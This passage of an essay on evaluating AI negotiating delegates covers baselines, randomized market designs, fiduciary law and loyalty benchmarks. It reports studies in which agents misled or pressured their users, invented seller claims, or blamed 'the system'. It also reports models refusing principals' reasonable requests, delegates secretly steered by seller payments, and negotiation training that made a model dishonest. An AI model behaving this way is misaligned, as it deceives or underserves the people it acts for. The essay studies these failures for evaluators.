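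In the simulation, introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare, because agents could then signal how strongly their principals wanted a match. Shahidi and colleagues also expect platforms to charge for actions that AI has made easy, such as posting. They cite Cloudflare, which manages website traffic and already lets site owners charge AI agents that crawl their pages. A small charge per message would discourage delegates from contacting sellers their principals hardly care about, though it would burden poorer people more.

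### How the unaided result changes

As delegates spread, what a person wins without one changes, most directly because more counterparts have delegates. Ben's unaided result drops from $500 to $400 when Carla gets one.

Sellers may also change their prices. *Too many bargainers spoil the broth*, by Gill and Thanassoulis, models firms that set a list price for customers who don't haggle. Hagglers can still buy at that price if bargaining fails, so a higher list price lets the firm get more from them. When more customers haggle, firms have more reason to raise it. The new hagglers still pay less than before, but existing hagglers and customers who never haggle pay more.

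Delegates could have this effect by haggling for people who used to pay the list price. Suppose sellers respond by raising the asking price of Ana's car from $11,800 to $11,950, so that she would now pay $11,600 alone instead of $11,400. A delegate that buys the car for $11,500 saves her $100 compared with negotiating alone, but she still pays $100 more than she would have if delegates had never become common.

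A delegate that does well with today's offers may do worse once sellers adapt to it. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two sellers of subscriptions with complicated fees. One AI buyer used a calculator, and another received a verified total price for each contract. With a fixed set of offers, the buyer with the calculator chose the best one 84% of the time, and the other did so 69% of the time. Ning then worked out which prices and fee descriptions the sellers would choose, given how each buyer behaved. In the stable outcome that was worst for consumers, the buyer with the calculator got a surplus of 33 units, and the buyer with verified prices got 53.

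A buyer can make fewer mistakes and still lose more if they come at the prices most profitable for sellers. Ning's reversal is uncertain, because repeating the analysis on resampled scenarios gave differences from 13 units in the calculator's favour to 34 against it. The simulation also had no unaided people, so it can't show whether either buyer does at least as well as its principal would have alone.

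AI can lower prices as well as raise them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shops with posted prices. In that model, an AI assistant can lower prices by showing shoppers a rival product they would have missed. An agent that chooses for shoppers can raise prices because it gives full weight to quality differences that people underrate, which lets sellers of better products charge more.

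People may get worse at haggling, too. If Ana sends a delegate to every negotiation for ten years, she will be out of practice, and might pay $11,600 for a car that once would have cost her $11,400. A delegate that pays $11,500 would then pass a test it would have failed ten years earlier, without having improved. This is a conjecture, but an evaluator could check it by giving regular users a test negotiation every few years.

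Even a delegate that nobody uses can affect results. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of 13 language models bargaining, negotiating and persuading to make more than 50,000 comparisons of what happens when a new model becomes available. In many of them, one side gained and the other lost. In up to three in ten of those cases, neither side would choose to use the new model, but its availability changed the market rules that a regulator would pick. A baseline in which nobody has a delegate should therefore be one in which no delegate is available.

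### When few people will go without

The unaided result also becomes harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when studying software developers. Its first experiment, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower. When it began a larger experiment that August, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were, and it considers the new results unreliable.

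The same could happen with negotiation. Suppose half of a delegate's users gain $200 from it and refuse to join any trial that might take it away, while the other half gain $40 and are willing to join. The trial will show an average gain of $40, although the average for all users is $120. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the users who gain most never enter the trial.

Paying people to negotiate without a delegate would bring some of them back. An evaluator could also remove the delegate for a single negotiation instead of a month, which asks less of each person. But neither method recreates a market without delegates, because the counterparts would still be using theirs.

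### Varying how many people have delegates

An ordinary trial gives delegates to some people in a market and compares them with others in the same market, which measures the first baseline. To measure the second, an evaluator has to randomize whole markets as well as individuals.

Suppose everyone in the $1,000 example bargains with a random partner, and the evaluator gives delegates to a different share of people in each of five cities.

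| Share with a delegate | Average with one | Average without one | Difference within the city | Average with one, compared with $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | $500 | none | none |
| 25% | $545 | $475 | +$70 | +$45 |
| 50% | $520 | $450 | +$70 | +$20 |
| 75% | $495 | $425 | +$70 | −$5 |
| 100% | $470 | none | none | −$30 |

A trial inside any one of the three mixed cities would find a gain of $70. Only the comparison with the first city reveals that people with delegates are worse off than before once more than 70% of the population has one. The two baselines differ by the spillover on people without delegates. With half the population delegating, for example,

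520 − 500 = (520 − 450) + (450 − 500) = 70 − 50 = 20.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study job counselling for young French graduates. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to each level of treatment, with counselling offered to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would receive the offer.

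After eight months, job seekers with an offer of counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those without an offer in the same areas. But the job seekers without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas with no counselling at all. The net gain from an offer was therefore about

2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4

points, which was not statistically significant. An ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job. The advantage of being offered counselling had disappeared after a year.

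Counselling could still have helped those who used it, even though the net gain was small. Among people who were unemployed at the start, only 43% of those offered counselling enrolled, and the rest presumably faced the same extra competition as people without an offer. Dividing the effect of an offer by 43% gives an effect of about 5.8 points for those who enrolled. Subtracting the 2.1 points lost to extra competition leaves them about 3.7 points better off than if the programme hadn't existed. This calculation assumes that the extra competition would have hurt everyone equally. Crépon and colleagues point out that the usual method needs this assumption when there are spillovers.

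The design needs a lot of data. Even with 235 markets, Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether displacement grew as more people had counselling. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates offered counselling from 25% to 75% raised the share among all young job seekers by just 9.5 percentage points. The 2.1-point loss was also only weakly significant.

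Markets also have to stay separate. Most of the French graduates who found work didn't have to move for it, so counselling in one town had little effect on other towns. Used-car buyers may travel further, and an online marketplace may cover a whole country. A platform could randomize by product category instead of by town, for example allowing delegates for bicycles but not cameras.

Keeping delegates out of the comparison markets would be harder still. The French researchers dropped the last groups of job seekers from their analysis because a new government scheme had begun to enrol people who were supposed to go without counselling. Similarly, anyone in a comparison market who has a phone might get a delegate from another company.

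### A fixed baseline, a refreshed one, or both

An evaluator who can't run such a trial can still choose which unaided results to use. The choice is between a fixed baseline, which is what people won alone at a stated date before delegates were common, and a refreshed baseline, which is what they would win alone now. Suppose an evaluator tracks the inflation-adjusted price of a car like Ana's for six years.

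| Year | Price alone that year | Price with the delegate | Against the refreshed baseline | Against the 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $11,400 | $11,200 | +$200 | +$200 |
| 2029 | $11,600 | $11,450 | +$150 | −$50 |
| 2032 | $11,900 | $11,600 | +$300 | −$200 |

The delegate's customers pay $400 more in 2032 than in 2026, but the delegate looks better than ever against the refreshed baseline because people without delegates are doing even worse. A company that published only this comparison could advertise a rising gain while every buyer was getting a worse deal.

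The refreshed baseline is still the right one for Ana's decision in 2032. She can't buy at 2026 prices, and going without the delegate would cost her $300.

The fixed baseline would reveal the decline, but it also counts every other change since 2026 as an effect of delegates. A shortage of cars, for example, could have raised prices. Suppose the evaluator has kept a few markets free of delegates, and buyers there pay $11,550 in 2032. Then $150 of the $500 increase in the price people pay alone would have happened anyway, and the other $350 would come from the spread of delegates, including any loss of haggling skill. Buyers with delegates are $50 worse off than buyers in the delegate-free markets, while their loss measured against the fixed baseline is $200.

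Where no such markets exist, an evaluator can adjust the fixed baseline for changes that have little to do with delegates, such as a shift in wholesale car prices. The adjustment will be rough, and if dealers also use delegates to buy at wholesale, it could remove part of the effect that the baseline is meant to detect.

Reports should include both baselines because they inform two different decisions. The pass or fail that a principal sees should use the refreshed baseline, since it reflects what she can actually do. The comparison with the fixed baseline should appear beside it, with that baseline's date, for marketplaces and regulators. If delegates' results keep rising relative to the refreshed baseline but fall relative to the fixed one, a better delegate is unlikely to solve the problem. Marketplaces and regulators could then consider charging for messages or offering sales in which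 neither side may use a delegate.

Evaluators have to collect the fixed baseline first, while many people still bargain for themselves, because nobody can collect it later. They would need to record unaided negotiations, including failed ones, with enough detail about the goods, buyers and sellers to match them to later cases.

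## The objection that the floor excuses mediocre delegates

Even a perfectly measured floor may be too low. Most people bargain badly, so a delegate can match them without being much good, and the floor falls further below what delegates could achieve as models improve. Users may not notice that their delegate is weak, and if they don't, they won't switch to a better one. A delegate can also cheat its principal and still pass if the principal gets at least what they would have won alone.

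### How little a pass can require

Many people never haggle, as the surveys of shoppers and job candidates showed. On their own, they pay the asking price or buy nothing, and a delegate hardly has to bargain to match that result.

In Microsoft Research's simulated marketplace, the seller's first price was always above the buyer's limit, so a buyer who refused to haggle would have gone without the product and earned a surplus of zero. The four AI buyers almost always closed a deal, but their average outcome optimality, the share of the bargaining range they won, was at or near zero. On a $2,000 range, a score of 0.02 is worth $40, which is a very poor result for a negotiator but still above the floor for a principal who would otherwise have walked away.

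When the researchers told the models to consult every source and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4's marketplace score rose by 0.12, or $240 on the same range. A company that compared its delegate only with people who don't haggle would pass it with or without the better instructions, so the test would give the company no reason to write them.

The problem gets worse as the best delegates improve. Suppose the best delegate on the market would buy the car for Ana at $11,200 this year, $10,900 next year and $10,500 the year after, while Ana alone would still pay $11,400. A delegate that pays $11,350 passes in all three years, but using it instead of the best one costs Ana $150 this year and $850 in the third.

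### Whether users notice a weak delegate

A low bar would matter less if customers abandoned weak delegates on their own. Project Deal, the marketplace for employees' belongings that Anthropic described in April 2026, offers some evidence on whether they would.

Each of the 69 participants had an agent in four simultaneous copies of the market. Two copies used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on only one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

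| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the same item, when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a seven-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are large in relative terms. In the real run, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku would cost each person

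2.7 × (2.68 + 2.45) = 13.85,

or about $14, plus whatever they lost by making fewer deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

People were assigned models at random, but the completed deals were not a random selection. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. A principal benefits from better opportunities as well as from better haggling, so this is more of a problem for measuring haggling skill than for judging the delegate as a whole.

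The participants' ratings barely reflected the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. By then they had seen the results of all four runs, although they didn't know which was real. An ordinary customer sees only one result, and so has even less information for judging the deal.

Still, the study doesn't prove that people can't tell. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices from their Opus run and 11 preferred those from Haiku. With so few people, the true share who prefer Opus could be from about 40% to nearly 80%. The fairness question is also a poor measure of noticing, since someone can know that a lamp might have fetched $3 more and still think the price was fair. And participants may have cared more about what they got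 (one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned) than about a few dollars.

Nobody in Project Deal bargained unaided, so the results don't show whether Haiku met the floor. It may well have done better than many of its users would have alone and still cost them money compared with Opus, much as weaker agents lost to stronger ones in *The Automated but Risky Game*. A customer in that position would have a delegate that meets the floor, would think the deals were fair, and wouldn't know that a better delegate was available.

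### A hidden $300

Suppose a loyal delegate would get Ana her car for $10,900. Under a secret arrangement, the seller pays the company that runs her delegate $300 for each sale and adds that amount to the price.

| | Ana pays | Seller keeps | Company secretly gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | $11,400 | $11,400 | $0 |
| Loyal delegate | $10,900 | $10,900 | $0 |
| Delegate with the secret payment | $11,200 | $10,900 | $300 |

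Ana saves $200 compared with haggling alone, so the delegate passes. She also pays $300 more than she would have with an honest one.

The company could take more than $300. The largest overcharge that still passes is the difference between Ana's unaided price and the loyal delegate's price:

11,400 − 10,900 = 500.

If a better model could get the car for $10,600, the limit would rise to $800. The more skilled the delegate and the weaker the principal, the more a dishonest company can take without failing the test.

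Ana might not lose anything if the seller would have charged $11,200 anyway and paid the $300 out of its own profit. She would then have no grounds to complain about the price, but she might still think that someone bargaining for her had no right to the seller's money. Under English law, a human agent would have no such right.

### Why the law doesn't accept a good result as a defence

Lawyers, trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, people who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. They can't keep a profit they make from their position unless that person gives informed consent. The best-known case is the House of Lords' decision in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966).

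Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. He and Tom Phipps, one of the trust's beneficiaries, attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf and decided that only a takeover would help. One of the trustees, an accountant named Fox, rejected the idea of the trust buying the shares, so the two men bought them with their own money. Fox said he was "only too glad". According to LawProf's case summary, *Boardman v Phipps*, they acted in good faith, and the trust's shares gained value along with theirs.

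The beneficiaries had done better than they would have without Boardman, so he had met something like the unaided floor. Tom Phipps's brother John still sued and won. The trial judge ordered the two men to give up their profit, minus what they had spent and a generous allowance for their work. The House of Lords upheld the order by three votes to two.

The UK Supreme Court upheld the rule against a direct challenge in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Several managers had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for. They asked the court to let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without breaching their duty. All seven judges dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, explained that the rule exists to deter people from giving in to temptation, and that it would deter them less if they could hope to argue their way out of giving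 up the profit.

His judgment separates two questions that the floor combines. When a principal claims compensation for a loss, a court asks what would have happened without the breach. The floor is a similar test, but it compares the result with having no delegate, whereas a court would compare it with having a loyal one. When a principal claims an agent's secret profit, the court does not ask whether the principal lost anything. In 2014, the same court ruled that a €10 million commission belonged to the buyers of a hotel in Monaco. The agent who negotiated the purchase for them had taken the commission from the seller.

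The strict rule has critics. Wilde, of the University of Reading, questions the Supreme Court's reasoning on causation and at least part of the outcome. One of the judges, Lord Leggatt, thought the law does require a causal link between the breach and the profit. Ana would still win under his view, because the company would not have received the $300 without betraying her.

*Boardman v Phipps* therefore supports only part of the objection. It shows that a principal's gain doesn't excuse a secret profit. But Boardman was honest, and the court's rule applies to honest people in order to deter dishonest ones, so the case doesn't show that everyone who breaks the rule intends to be disloyal.

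Ana may also find it hard to use the rule against an AI company. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that American law treats software as its user's tool, and that courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the developer without new legislation. It calls on Congress to create such a duty for companies whose AI agents act for consumers. Companies could also promise loyalty in their contracts, but *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) found no such promise in the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok in April 2026.

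### When an ordinary commission is enough

An agent can serve clients badly without being bribed. The estate agents in Levitt and Syverson's study, for example, sold their own homes for nearly 4% more than clients' comparable homes.

How agents are paid could explain this. Suppose a client pays 6% of the sale price, of which the agent who handles the sale keeps 1.5%. Holding out for another $10,000 would bring the client $9,400 and the agent only $150. An agent selling their own home keeps nearly all of the extra money, so they have more reason to wait. Other causes could also contribute to the gap. For example, agents may be more patient sellers or keep their homes in better condition.

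The floor wouldn't detect such a gap. Suppose a client would sell a home for $275,000 without an agent, and an agent sells it for $300,000. After the commission, the client keeps $282,000, so the agent clears the floor by $7,000. The agent would have sold the same home for about $312,000 if it had been the agent's own.

A company that earns a fee each time its delegate closes a deal has the same reason to prefer quick deals. An evaluator could copy Levitt and Syverson's method by comparing the prices the delegate gets for customers with the prices it gets when buying similar goods for the company. This would show whether the company gives its customers its best effort, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know how well the customers bargain.

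### Misconduct that leaves no trace in the price

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether misconduct shows up in results. Eight AI models played seven negotiation games over 11,200 runs. In some runs, one agent could consult its user privately and needed the user's consent to close a deal. In others, the agents had only a written description of what their users wanted.

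Agents with a user to consult won 13.7% more on average, but they misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of those runs. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept a deal by saying the seller would not go any lower, though the seller had never said that.

This misconduct was almost unrelated to how much the agents won. Misreporting, the most common kind, had a correlation of 0.03 with the payout. An evaluator who saw only the payouts could not have identified the agents that misled their users.

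Some of the behaviour looks more like confusion than betrayal. One agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system". Misconduct also occurred in 8.6% of runs where the user replied to every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you."

GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the users in these games, and another AI model judged the agents' conduct. Real people might catch more of the false reports, or fall for more of them. The near-zero correlation is also an average over many games, so misreporting may still have cost some users money, for example when an invented deadline led them to accept a bad price.

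### Testing loyalty directly

Since results reveal so little about loyalty, some researchers test it separately. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which an agent represents one person while talking to another. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone. The tests cover six kinds of failure:

- revealing a secret, such as the lowest price a seller would take
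- giving in to pressure
- hinting that the principal is desperate
- putting a secret into an email or advertisement
- exposing a third party's private information
- refusing the principal's own reasonable requests.

The last category matters because an agent that refused everything would never leak a secret. Three of the 13 models failed mainly this way. GPT-5, for instance, failed 71% of the time. Nine others failed in less than 20% of runs, through both leaks and refusals, and one fell in between. All 13 are now well behind the best available models, so these rates are weak evidence about current delegates.

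Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measure how much another party could work out from the agent's messages. They give each secret a weight from 1 to 3 and score how far the other side could recover it, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The leakage score is

(sum of weight × recovery) ÷ (sum of weights).

Suppose Ana has three secrets: her $12,000 limit, with a weight of 3; the fact that she needs a car by Friday, with a weight of 2; and the fact that her old one has broken down, with a weight of 1. If the seller can work out her limit and nothing else, the score is

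(3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5.

The delegate gets this score even if the seller never uses the information and Ana pays a good price. Huang and colleagues found that general ability did not guarantee loyalty. GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than most models in PrincipalBench, revealed a user's budget in a rental negotiation.

The two teams disagree about whether protecting a principal's secrets must make a delegate less useful. Li and Shi tried new instructions and retraining, and found that reducing either leaks or refusals increased the other. They believe this trade-off is inherent. Huang and colleagues trained small models against an AI opponent that tried to extract secrets. Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and the models got up to 11 points better at their tasks. This suggests the trade-off may not be as rigid as Li and Shi think, and that a more discreet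 delegate can also be a better bargainer.

None of these tests would reveal Ana's missing $300. PrincipalBench's six categories don't include payments from the other side, and Huang and colleagues look only at leaks and manipulation. Greenwood does test whether a commission sways an agent, for example when it recommends a television and one brand pays 3% on each sale. But only three of his 47 scenarios involved such a payment. The model he tested, GPT-4o-mini, passed all three after he told it its duties in detail. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

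Even a much larger set of scenarios could miss the problem, because the company could train the model to bargain less hard with certain sellers without any mention of the payment. Evidence of that would be in the company's contracts and accounts, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements. Someone other than the users would have to look for this kind of steering because, as they point out, users can't see it and usually lose too little to sue over it.

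### What a defender of the floor can say

A defender can reply that the floor is a minimum standard, not a target, much as a building code keeps houses from collapsing without describing a good house. A pass means that Ana is no worse off with the delegate than without it, which is what she needs to know when deciding whether to delegate at all. If the only delegate on offer pays $11,200, she should use it even if its company is secretly taking $300, because she would pay $11,400 without it.

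This is a good answer when Ana is considering only one delegate. If she has ten and nine of them pass, the floor doesn't help her choose among those nine. A pass can also become a target if companies advertise it and customers can't see anything better. Project Deal suggests this could happen, although the evidence is thin.

A stricter bar could also hurt the people who most need help. Suppose Claire is selling a sofa with a bargaining range of $200, and would win $60 of it alone. A basic delegate wins $80 and costs $5, leaving her with $75. An advanced one wins $100 but costs $50, leaving her with $50. If a regulator banned every delegate that won less than half of the range, only the advanced one would remain. Claire would then do better to sell the sofa herself, and would end up $15 worse off than with the basic delegate. A strong negotiator who wins $110 alone needs neither delegate,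 so the ban would not affect them.

That argument works against a higher standard of skill but does little to defend secret payments. The best defense of them is that payments from sellers could make a delegate free, which would help people who can't afford a fee, but this only justifies payments the user knows about. The English rule already allows a fiduciary to keep a profit if the principal gives fully informed consent, so a company could tell Ana about the $300 and let her decide.

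### The careful and competent standard

Agency law addresses the problem of unskilled principals through the duty of care, which Greenwood describes as the diligence that a competent peer would have shown. A court therefore compares a lawyer's work with that of other lawyers, however badly the client would have argued the case alone.

Britain has chosen a similar standard for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim resembles the comparison with a market in which nobody has a delegate. Neither aim depends on how well the passenger drives, so a reckless driver's automated car is held to the same standard as anyone else's.

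The same approach would protect weak negotiators from getting weaker service. One way to apply it is Microsoft Research's conduct score, which compares a delegate's conduct with that of a reasonable negotiator. The score doesn't penalise bad luck or reward a lucky deal. But most of the models in that test were diligent and still got poor terms, so a competence standard has to look at results as well as conduct.

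The comparison with driving fails in two ways. First, a bad driver can kill a stranger, which is a strong reason to keep unsafe cars off the road even if their owners would accept the risk. A weak delegate mostly costs its own principal money, so a warning label may be enough. Second, all drivers can become safer at once, but a buyer and seller bargaining over a price divide a fixed total. If the standard were 60% of the bargaining range, their delegates could never both meet it in the same deal, so the evaluator would have to test every delegate against the same set of counterparts.

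Such a standard can get stricter over time without anyone having to predict how fast models will improve. Suppose the evaluator sets it at the price the median delegate on the market got from the test sellers in the previous year. If that price was $11,100, Ana's delegate passes the floor at $11,200 but misses the competence standard by $100. If next year's standard is $10,900, her delegate will miss it by $300 unless the company improves the delegate. Missing the standard would lower the delegate's published grade but wouldn't remove it from sale, so Claire could still use the basic one for her sofa.

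Pressure to get better prices may make delegates less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had accidentally made the model more dishonest. Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but worse at negotiating good deals. An evaluator who demands better prices should therefore also check for lies.

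### What a higher bar can't fix

Reporting a competence grade alongside the floor answers most of the complaint that the bar is low. If evaluators publish the grades, users who can't tell a weak delegate from a strong one can use them to compare delegates. With only the floor, these users still can't tell the difference, as Project Deal's participants couldn't, so the second complaint still applies to anyone who would rely on a pass.

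Raising the bar by any realistic amount doesn't answer the complaint about disloyalty. If the bar is $11,100, a company whose delegate could get the car for $10,900 can still overcharge Ana by $200. To leave no room for cheating, the evaluator would have to set the bar at the best price this delegate could have got from this seller, and a dishonest company would hide that price.

An evaluator who can see the company's contracts could run a better test, in which the delegate bargains with two groups of test sellers. Both groups would have the same cars and the same limits, but only one would have agreed to pay the company. If the delegate pays sellers in that group $300 more on average, the agreement is costing customers money, whatever they would have paid alone. The test would miss a commission that leaves prices unchanged, so the evaluator would also have to check the company's accounts.
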